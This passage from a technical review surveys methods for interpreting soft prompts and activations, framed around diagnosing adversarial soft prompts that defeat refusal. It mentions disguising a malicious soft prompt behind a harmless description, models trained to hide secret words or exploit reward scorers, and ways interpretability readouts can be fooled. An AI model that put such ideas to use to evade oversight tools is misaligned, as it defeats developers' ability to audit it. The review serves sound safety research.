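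The "yes" found by projection may reflect the main effect of the soft prompt. With the best soft prompts, the model answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% without one. About 62% of the correct answers in this dataset are "yes", so the soft prompt may just have switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". For an adversarial soft prompt, the equivalent word would probably be one that begins a compliant answer, which would only restate the attacker's objective.

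An ordinary projection can also produce fluent but wrong text if the optimisation started from real words. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* started from "a photo of a", and the nearest words after training were mostly still those words. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), the nearest token to a trained vector was usually the blank space it had started from. If an attacker started from a polite sentence, the projection might return that sentence, and a developer could wrongly conclude that politeness had defeated the safety training. One safeguard would be to repeat the optimisation from several unrelated starting points and ignore any words that change with the starting point.

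### Do soft prompts live apart from words?

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those containing natural language. They conclude that comparing the two directly may mislead. Projection would make more sense if training drew soft prompts towards the embeddings of real tokens.

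The separation may depend on how the engineer trains the vectors. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, trained sets of 20 vectors on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using different starting points and learning rates. Some vectors ended up among the token embeddings and others far from them. Training took longer from distant starting points but reached the same quality. Sedov and colleagues judged position mainly from two-dimensional plots, which can hide distances in the other dimensions. Still, their results suggest that a soft prompt's position depends more on where it started than on what it does.

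Moving a soft prompt closer to real tokens does not necessarily make it easier to read either. *Are All Models Multimodal?* also mapped the speech vectors from one language model into the input space of another. Some of the mapped vectors were about as close to their nearest tokens as real tokens are to one another, but the second model still couldn't decode the speech from them. The "Be concise" vectors worked despite being far from every token, so distance to the nearest token doesn't reliably show whether a model can use a vector.

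### One word nearby, another in the picture

The clearest evidence of what happens inside one of these regions comes from models that handle images. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 vectors, each to stand for one of 40 visual concepts, such as a sombrero or a duck. They used one model that generates pictures, one that locates objects and one that classifies images. They started each vector at the embedding of an existing word and limited how far training could move it.

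Performance stopped improving once a vector could move half the distance from its starting word to the nearest other word. By the D/2 argument, a vector within that limit still projects to the starting word. The starting word also didn't need to be related to the concept, as a vector next to "cat" could produce a vase just as well as one next to "vase".

Trabucco and colleagues then looked at how the picture generator processed a vector that started at "strawberry" and was trained to produce sombreros. The generator uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into instructions for the picture. When they cut off the encoder after its early layers, the generator drew strawberries, but with all the layers in place it drew sombreros. So the nearest word correctly described the early processing, which the later layers overrode. A method that uses only the input vectors can't detect this.

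Trabucco and colleagues liken these learned vectors to adversarial attacks, partly because the vectors seldom work on other models. The models use different coordinates, so they fitted a linear map between the models' word embeddings, using more than 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words left out of the fitting still worked almost as well after conversion, but the learned vectors lost much of their effect.

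This is stronger evidence of model-specific behaviour than a failure to transfer without the map would be. The rotated coordinates that Gupta and colleagues described probably did not cause the failure, because the map should have corrected for them, and its success with ordinary words suggests that it did. But the learned vectors lie close to ordinary words, so a small error in the map could erase the differences from those words that gave the vectors their effect. The experiment does not show whether the second model lacks the same weakness or the map is too imprecise to reach it.

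### The price of readable prompts

If projection fails because nothing in training encourages readable vectors, an engineer could add readability to the training objective. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* sets two requirements. The projected text should be faithful, meaning it stays close to the soft prompt in position, output or performance, which is a weaker requirement than causal faithfulness. It should also be scrutable, meaning a person can understand it.

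To measure scrutability, the paper uses perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. For a text of L tokens, it is

exp(−(1/L) · Σ log Pr(token | earlier tokens)).

The main experiment avoids the projection problem by searching directly for five-token texts that help a small model tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When the program rewarded only accuracy, it found a text that scored 81%. Adding a small reward for low perplexity lowered the score to 71%. A third setting scored 50%, but it didn't reward accuracy, so that result can't be used to measure a trade-off between accuracy and low perplexity.

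Even a 10-point loss in accuracy made the text barely more readable. It changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and neither looks like an instruction about film reviews. With 15 tokens, the program lowered perplexity by repeating "Manager" and "State", because repeated words are easy to predict. The experiment shows a conflict between accuracy and perplexity, but perplexity is a poor measure of meaning. The models were also very small by current standards.

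Results on Gemma suggest that soft prompts can sometimes be made readable with almost no loss of effectiveness. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes retraining the "Be concise" vectors inside sentence frames such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". The new vectors closed 99% of the gap, compared with 97% before, and the model could now describe them correctly when asked. For vectors trained to imitate a literary persona created by altering the model's activations, the frames reduced the share of the gap closed from 76% to 66%.

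These few demonstrations, all on one model, suggest that making a soft prompt readable may weaken it only slightly when a short text already expresses the behaviour, and more when none does. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on an adversarial soft prompt. If the attack were much weaker when trained inside a sentence frame, that would suggest the original relied on something that words don't easily express. Even if it were only slightly weaker, the readable prompt might not explain the original, because training inside a frame produces a new soft prompt, which might defeat refusal in a different way.

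### Whether other methods inherit the problem

Khashabi and colleagues argue that almost any rule that assigns vectors to tokens has the many-to-one problem, not only the dot product. They are right, but a shared reading is harmless if the vectors also share a meaning. Thousands of slightly different vectors might all make a model rhyme, and "Reply in rhyming couplets" would describe them all well. The problem with projection is that it gives the same reading to vectors with unrelated effects.

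Ju and colleagues tried to capture more of each vector by writing it as a weighted mixture of many tokens. On their four tasks, the mixtures scored between 67% and 75%, well above the nearest tokens but 3 to 12 points below the original soft prompts. But a mixture is still a vector that no one could type, so its success doesn't show that any text would work. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so many mixtures can produce the same vector. Ju and colleagues choose among them partly by how closely each token, used alone, makes the model behave like the soft prompt.

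That choice favours words that suit the task. Ju and colleagues tested the method on vectors made from known words. One vector was exactly the embedding of "cat", but the method gave "cat" only 1.3% of the weight, apparently because the word didn't help in judging film reviews. Projection by distance would have recovered it. The mixture method seems better at finding words related to what a soft prompt does than at finding what is in the vector, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for the cause of an attack.

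Other methods run the soft prompt through the model before reading it. They can in principle distinguish two vectors with the same nearest token, because the later layers will respond differently to each. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) often obtained accurate task descriptions this way on some of the datasets that Khashabi and colleagues had used. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a translator on pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions, and it also produces fluent text. Waywardness therefore doesn't refute these methods. An engineer might be able to fool them too, by rewarding a chosen description during training instead of a chosen position, and could use this to hide a malicious soft prompt behind a harmless description.

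A more basic limit applies to every method that produces text. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts can change a network's activations in ways that real tokens cannot, and that they can be effective even in untrained networks. Words have no meaning in an untrained network, so soft prompts must work there without relying on meaning. In a trained language model, a soft prompt can use the meanings of words, but optimisation can also exploit effects that don't depend on them.

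## Getting a language model to describe a soft prompt

A model given a harmless soft prompt often describes its task readably and correctly. But the descriptions seldom explain how the soft prompt makes the model do the task, and some of the most fluent ones are wrong. Both problems are serious for an adversarial soft prompt, because a developer already knows its task and wants to learn how it succeeds.

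### Copying a soft prompt into a second prompt

Ramati and colleagues' method, InSPEcT, runs the same model twice. The first run processes the soft prompt and saves the activation for each of its vectors at one chosen layer. In the second run, the model receives a text that lists a few other classification tasks with their possible answers, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam. The text ends with a row of placeholder letters, one for each vector in the soft prompt. At a second chosen layer, the saved activations replace those of the placeholders, and the model continues the text. If the saved activations represent a task, the model is likely to describe it in the format of the examples. For a soft prompt for classifying film reviews, one result was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

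Ramati and colleagues tested this on three Llama chat models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used the five tasks from the waywardness experiments but left one out of the results because its soft prompts were inaccurate and hard to interpret. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors, saving copies during training. They scored each description by the share of the task's possible answers it included, and by its word overlap with correct descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. The best descriptions included every answer and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9.

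Both measures give high scores to some inaccurate descriptions. When the second prompt was empty, one description of a news-sorting soft prompt named all four correct topics, but also nine others, including fashion and gadgets. Four graduate students rated a sample of descriptions for accuracy from 1 to 4, and half of the 36 descriptions with an overlap above 0.8 got only a 2.

On all three models, the descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt became more accurate, which is better evidence that they depend on it. The example tasks in the second prompt came from the same small set throughout, so they can't explain the improvement.

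This does not necessarily mean that a very effective attack would be easy to describe. A soft prompt for classification has to make the model produce one of a few words, such as "positive" or "negative", so it is not surprising that those words appear in the description. An adversarial soft prompt has no such short list of outputs.

Ramati and colleagues also used some accurate descriptions as prompts, although they had not designed the method for this. On film reviews, the description scored 75%, compared with 90% for the soft prompt. On telling subjective from objective sentences, the description scored 62% against 96%. On news topics, a list containing all four correct answers scored 8.4%, which is worse than guessing, against 95% for the soft prompt. The list probably failed because it didn't tell the model to reply with one of the listed words. A description can therefore be right about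 the task and still be a poor functional match for the soft prompt.

### Descriptions that pointed to a shortcut

In the nearest precedent for diagnosing an attack, Ramati and colleagues looked for shortcuts that soft prompts had learned from their training data. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that certain words in SNLI go with certain answers more often than they should, so a model can score well by spotting those words instead of comparing the sentences.

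They trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each on SNLI and saved copies of them during eight passes through the data. They then changed the second prompt in InSPEcT to ask which features the model used for each answer. They counted how often the replies contained the 15 words with the strongest misleading associations, five for each answer. These cue words became more frequent early in training. Two comparison groups, one of common words from the replies and one of random words, became less frequent.

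The next step was to check whether the soft prompts that produced a cue word also made biased predictions. For a word such as "outside", which goes with "follows", the measure is

bias = share of pairs predicted "follows" − share that really are "follows",

counting only pairs that contain the word. If 65% of those pairs really are "follows" and the model predicts 70%, the bias is 5 points. When a cue word appeared in the description, the bias was generally positive. When it did not, the bias centred on zero. A sign test, which compares how often results fall on each side of zero, gave p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

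That number probably overstates the certainty. All the data come from ten training runs, and successive copies of one soft prompt resemble each other, so they are not independent tests. The result is also a correlation. During training, a soft prompt may come to represent what SNLI sentences are about and separately start to favour certain answers, in which case the cue words would appear alongside the bias without causing it. Words that are common in SNLI but don't favour any answer would have been a more informative comparison group. Ramati and colleagues leave causal tests to later work, and suggest editing a description, turning it back into a soft prompt and measuring what changes.

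They also knew which words to look for. Nobody has a list of such words for an adversarial soft prompt, so an investigator would have to judge which parts of a description mattered.

A smaller case came closer to an open-ended diagnosis. Soft prompts for grading film reviews on a five-point scale reached only 50 to 60% accuracy, and their descriptions often mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". When Ramati and colleagues examined the errors of soft prompts with such descriptions, they found that the model had labelled 40% of the "great" reviews "good" and half of the "terrible" ones "bad". The absence of "great" and "terrible" from the descriptions had pointed to a real weakness, although one might have guessed anyway that the model would confuse neighbouring grades.

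### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues found InSPEcT difficult to apply to new tasks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, which gives 1,024 combinations of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy to, and most produce nonsense. They chose the combination whose output best matched known task descriptions. Even so, for a soft prompt that sorted sentences by musical instrument, InSPEcT returned one of its own example tasks, distinguishing Shakespeare from Marlowe.

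An adversarial soft prompt would have no known description to guide the choice of layers. An investigator who tried all 1,024 combinations and kept the most plausible text would be choosing the text that best matched what they already believed.

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. They fine-tuned a copy of the Llama model that the soft prompts were made for, so that it would produce a written instruction when given a soft prompt's vectors. The training pairs came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with instructions. For each of 539 tasks, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on 450 examples and paired it with the task's instruction and ten paraphrases of that instruction. They kept another 96 tasks for testing.

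The main test used the translated text as a prompt and compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The measure was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The original soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the translations 0.22, so the translations retained

0.22 / 0.70 ≈ 0.31

of the performance, or 32% in the paper's own figure, which presumably uses unrounded scores. InSPEcT retained 13%.

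On the training tasks, the real instructions scored about 0.24, roughly a third of what the soft prompts achieved, so the translations' similar shortfall doesn't show that they lost two thirds of the content. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples can learn exactly how an answer should look, including its length and format, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Of the held-out tasks, the translation matched or beat the real instruction on about a quarter, and matched or beat a generic prompt with no information about the task on 84%.

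However, some of the 0.22 did not come from the vectors. For each task, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated several translations and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the translator scored 0.18.

Individual translations ranged from correct to entirely wrong:

| What the soft prompt was trained to do | What the translator described |
|---|---|
| Sort film reviews into positive and negative | Sorting film reviews into positive and negative |
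| Tell human essays from machine-written ones | Telling human articles from machine-written ones |
| Judge whether one sentence could be the result of another | Judging whether an explanation for a plot hole is plausible |
| Sort sentences into subjective and objective | Sorting Amazon food reviews into subjective and objective |
| Grade film reviews on a five-point scale | Sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information |

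The second of these is strong evidence that the translator extracts information from the vectors, because the task is too unusual to be a likely guess. The translator invented the plot holes and the food reviews as settings, but it got the core of the task right. The translation in the last row, from the dataset SST-5, is entirely wrong, though it is as fluent and specific as the others and defines each of its three categories.

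The SST-5 soft prompt apparently contained the information that the translator failed to report. Kongsomjit and colleagues had trained another translator on 5,500 artificial tasks to list only a task's possible answers. For SST-5, it named all five grades, along with some extra words such as "wonderful". A confident description of the wrong mechanism would be much harder to catch with an adversarial soft prompt, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

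The list-making translator also did well on soft prompts that worked badly. One soft prompt, for sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, was right only 41% of the time, but the translator named all five categories. This goes against the trend Ramati and colleagues found. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a soft prompt may contain the right instructions while the model fails to carry them out.

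If so, a translator can report information that barely affects the model's behaviour. Its training rewards it for finding anything in the vectors that helps predict the instruction, whether or not the model uses that information. A description of an attack could accurately report what the vectors contain and still miss what stops the model from refusing.

### Asking the model directly

A simpler method is to put the vectors in an ordinary prompt and ask the model what they mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with a single vector that stood for an invented word. They trained it inside the request "Give me a ___ answer" until a small Gemma model gave a particular kind of answer, such as a short, flattering or wrong one. Then they asked the model to describe the word and replaced the word with the model's description.

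Across seven kinds of answer, the vectors closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, and their descriptions closed 83%. The vector that made the model refuse closed 95% of the gap and its description closed 76%, so a model can put at least part of a refusal-related vector into words. An adversarial soft prompt does the opposite, and removing refusal may be harder to describe than causing it.

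The least successful description was for a vector that made the model overuse the word "like". The description closed only 32% of the gap, while the vector closed all of it. Other self-descriptions worked even though they made little sense. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 43 sentences to 16, although "lack" doesn't ordinarily mean "brief".

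How well a model can describe a soft prompt depends heavily on the surrounding text. In a small experiment, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained ten vectors to make a model add or multiply numbers without being told to. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When two numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it usually named the operation correctly. Similarly, a model might be able to describe an adversarial soft prompt only when it appears next to a harmful request. But the soft prompt might then make the model comply with the request and ignore the question about the vectors.

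The same work includes a control that most studies of this kind lack, repeating the procedure without the soft prompt. Its main experiments use soft prompts that help a model locate objects in images. The model described the objects with the soft prompt in place, then condensed its descriptions into a written instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the one produced without the soft prompt scored 12.2. The soft prompt helped on ten of the 20 datasets and hurt on the other ten, so nearly all of the instruction's value came from the model looking at the images.

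A study of adversarial soft prompts would need this control too. Even without the soft prompt, a model given a harmful request and a compliant answer can easily generate an explanation for the compliance, so only what the soft prompt adds to that explanation could count as evidence about the attack.

### Finding true descriptions to learn from

To train a translator for adversarial soft prompts, researchers would need many soft prompts whose correct descriptions they already knew. The attacker's usual objective doesn't supply these descriptions. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show one way to build such examples. They gave a model a hidden instruction to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors to make the same model produce the same numbers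 without the instruction.

In this set-up, a correct text exists. If s* is the hidden instruction and s is any other text, the average error of s in predicting the numbers is

error(s) = constant + KL(outputs under s* ‖ outputs under s),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the two texts produce identical output probabilities. No text can therefore predict the numbers better than the hidden instruction. By extending the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues from activations to outputs, Hu and colleagues argue that almost surely no other text does equally well.

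The researchers put the soft prompt in place of the model's instructions and asked the model to repeat them. The program built the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predicted the numbers. Of 20 recovered texts, 18 named the right animal. Seven other methods, which searched for a text without asking the model to describe a soft prompt, never named the animal. Those methods had the same data, so the soft prompt evidently made the hidden instruction easier to find.

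Hu and colleagues then studied traits more closely related to safety. From a public set of preference data, in which each example has a better and a worse response, they selected examples that made models flattering or malicious when trained on them. From these examples, the method often recovered texts that described the trait, whereas randomly chosen examples almost always gave generic texts. The recovered texts also contained invented details. One told the model to compliment people but added that it was very judgmental about carbohydrates.

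The same method could produce training pairs for a translator. Researchers would write an instruction that changes a model's behaviour, record the model's answers, and train a soft prompt to reproduce them. But every soft prompt made this way would imitate a text, unlike an ordinary adversarial soft prompt. A translator trained only on these imitations might return a fluent instruction for any vectors it was given, as happened with SST-5.

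A known instruction also explains where the data came from, but not necessarily how the vectors work, as in the nursery-book example. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their translator, which never learns to describe the method for solving a task because its training texts state only what the task is. They propose building tasks out of smaller steps that the translator can already name.

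The SNLI experiment suggests that researchers could also plant a misleading cue in the training data, then remove it from the test sentences and see whether accuracy falls. If it does, the soft prompt relies on the cue, and a true description has to mention it. The equivalent for safety would be an adversarial soft prompt that researchers had already shown, by intervention, to defeat refusal in a particular way. Training a translator would take hundreds of these prompts, so researchers would first have to explain many attacks by other means.

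## Describing the internal activations an input produces

A soft prompt's effect depends on how the model's later layers process its vectors. In the experiment by Trabucco and colleagues, the word nearest to a trained vector was "strawberry", but the later layers turned the vector into a sombrero. An investigator can therefore run the model on the soft prompt and read the resulting activations. InSPEcT does this at the soft prompt's own positions, using a model that was not trained to describe activations. Newer methods train a model to describe them and work at any position in the text.

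The activations at positions after the soft prompt may be the most useful to describe. These positions hold real tokens, which make up the harmful request and the markers that open the model's reply. The first word of the reply depends on the activation at the last of these tokens, so a successful attack must have changed that activation by the final layer. The investigator can run the same tokens without the soft prompt and compare the activations.

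### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains a question in plain English and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the placeholder's own activation h to

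h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the activation under study and ‖v‖ is its length. If h has length 10 and v has length 300, the program adds a vector of length 10 that points the same way as v. Activations from different layers can vary greatly in length, and this step puts them all on one scale.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, a model was following a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about that instruction. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, for example whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

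Predicting nearby tokens is useful practice for a model learning to describe activations, but it also rewards echoing, which means restating the input text instead of describing the activation. An echoed description can be accurate and still contain only what a person could learn by reading the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could report facts that were not in the prompt. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then ran the models on a sentence containing only a person's name and asked the oracles questions such as what that person's favourite food was. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, reached 35%. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from the fine-tuned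 models. They could evidently report information that was not in the text, though not reliably.

Oracles also tend to guess when they have little evidence, because their training did not teach them to express doubt. Leading questions can make this worse. If an investigator asks whether a model under attack is treating the request as fiction, the oracle might answer yes largely because the question mentions fiction.

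### Text that has to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only that text and turns it into a vector R(z). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between this vector and the original activation:

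L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²].

E stands for the average over many activations and the texts written for them. The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than returning the average every time, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a recipe and (0, 1) from a contract. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. The verbaliser describes them as "cooking" and "law", and the reconstructor turns these words into (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). Each squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so

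FVE = 1 − 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.84.

A verbaliser that started as an unmodified copy of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that another model had written of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding the verbaliser for texts that led to a close reconstruction. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries helped keep the text readable.

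In one case study, the researchers examined why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it, often before the message had given any plausible cue. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

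People hope to do the same with an adversarial soft prompt, using a description of it to find a fault in the training. But the researchers could confirm their guess because the bad examples were in the training data. If safety training fails because some kind of example is missing, there may be nothing in the data to find.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a more controlled test. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and an auditing program had to discover this hidden motive. The program succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools for reading the model's internals.

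### Words that models learned to hide

Another way to test for echoing is to use a word that influences a model's behaviour but never appears in the text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested twelve fine-tuned models, three for each of four open models. Each gave hints about a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. The autoencoders came from the original models and received no further training. The texts they produced contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

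In the control, the three versions of each model processed identical text that contained none of the secret words. The autoencoder named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions in this text and another version's word at no more than 2.8%, which echoing can't explain. A secret word is an easy target, though, because it is a single common noun and the fine-tuning focused entirely on it. An adversarial soft prompt may affect a model in a way that has no simple name.

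Torrielli and colleagues also tested attacks written in ordinary text. In one dataset, the attack was an instruction hidden in the material that the model was supposed to process. Texts from positions within the hidden instruction were about the attack 13 to 66 times as often as texts from other positions. Echoing could explain this difference, since the instruction was there to copy. In another dataset, people had written attacks to hijack a model, and a judge model classed 68% to 86% of all the texts as relevant to the threat. However, the model's instructions told it to protect an access code, so a text could be classed as relevant for describing those instructions rather than the attack. A harmful request would create the same problem, because a text about danger or refusal might come from the request alone.

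Autoencoders do copy their input to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The standard version, which reads one position, copied runs averaging 2.8 tokens from the input. A version that reads 12 consecutive positions copied runs averaging 11.2 tokens. Copying is an effective way to get a good score. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position autoencoder.

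Researchers might hope to get better readings by training an oracle on the very activations they want to understand. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. The clearest results came from copies fine-tuned on nothing but this word game:

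| What the oracle was trained on | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of fine-tuning from a few of the oracle's middle layers, the word became a more likely answer again. The oracle had apparently learned to leave out something that was present throughout its training. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret instead of hinting at it.

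An oracle for attacks could develop the same blind spot. If researchers trained it only on activations produced under one universal soft prompt, every example would contain that prompt's effect, and the oracle might learn to ignore it. Training on many different soft prompts, along with ordinary inputs, would probably reduce the risk.

### False text with a good score

The texts that autoencoders produce often contain false details. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, one text included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that was not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions. Deleting true claims from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim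 was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a judge model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could refute. Using this reward from the start of training made the texts vague. The judge checked claims against the input and its likely continuations but ignored claims about the model's internal state, which matter most for an attack because an investigator wants to know why the model complied.

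The FVE doesn't separate true descriptions from false ones either. Suppose the verbaliser in the earlier example writes "law" for the recipe and "cooking" for the contract, and the reconstructor learns to reverse the swap. The reconstructed vectors are the same as before, so the FVE is still 0.84, but both descriptions are wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of the texts, then

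(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

where ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. The relabelling and its reversal cancel, so no reconstruction score can detect that the texts now mean something else to a human reader.

There is some evidence that trained autoencoders mostly use words in their normal sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly each time. If the texts had relied on a private code based on exact wording, the FVE would probably have dropped much more. But in some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

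The readability of an autoencoder's descriptions seems to depend more on its starting point than on its reconstruction score. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained an autoencoder that began with implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but a judge considered only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with an already low 7.6% for the standard version.

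Denamganaï also measured how much a reader could learn from the texts, using about 95 real conversations for each of two models. Automated readers had to pick the true account of a conversation from several accounts. A score of 0% meant the evidence was no more useful than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant perfect accuracy. When the false accounts described other conversations, the readers scored 58% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two details changed, a language model reading the autoencoder's text scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3. The same reader scored at least 92% with the conversation itself and 19% with an activation oracle's answers.

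An autoencoder's text might therefore show that an attack is related to fiction without showing whether the model treats the request as fiction or treats the user as a novelist. A developer would need to know which, because each points to a different gap in the training.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this limit is built into the method. A description only has to identify an activation to succeed, and it can do that without correctly explaining what the activation does. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

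The main reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the texts. When the model was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

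In another experiment, a model was asked for an odd number and given a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the autoencoder's text, and adding the resulting difference in the same way, made the model give odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show that the activation affects the answer, but deny that they show it is a belief about rewards. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. That seems right, but a developer investigating an attack may not need to settle the question. If editing the word "fiction" in a description made the model refuse again, that would be useful to know whether or not the activation was a belief.

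### Explaining why a model gave an answer

To explain an attack, a description has to identify what made the model comply. Bazzani and Mossing tested a similar ability with harmless multiple-choice questions. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model chose the marked answer but got the question right without the square, the square had caused the mistake. In other cases, the model gave the same wrong answer with or without the square. A judge model had to use the autoencoder's text to distinguish the two cases.

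The judge's performance improved during the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving, although the reconstructions kept getting better. Changes to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite another study in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

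By contrast, Denamganaï found that in other models given a similar kind of hint, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the hint never appeared in the autoencoder's texts. This is probably because the cause of one answer makes up a tiny share of an activation, so mentioning it hardly improves the reconstruction. The cause of compliance could be missing from a description for the same reason, even if it was the most important fact about the attack.

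Longer training can also make the texts less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the texts at first became better at revealing how Qwen3-8B might have solved a maths problem and when a book was written. They later became worse at both, while the reconstructions kept improving.

The same evaluation shows that the texts can still reveal information that a model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B guessed the period of a book, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essay writer more accurately from the autoencoder's texts than from the document itself, for almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better than Qwen3-8B when both had only the document, so some of the texts' advantage may disappear with more capable models.

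### Comparing activations with and without the soft prompt

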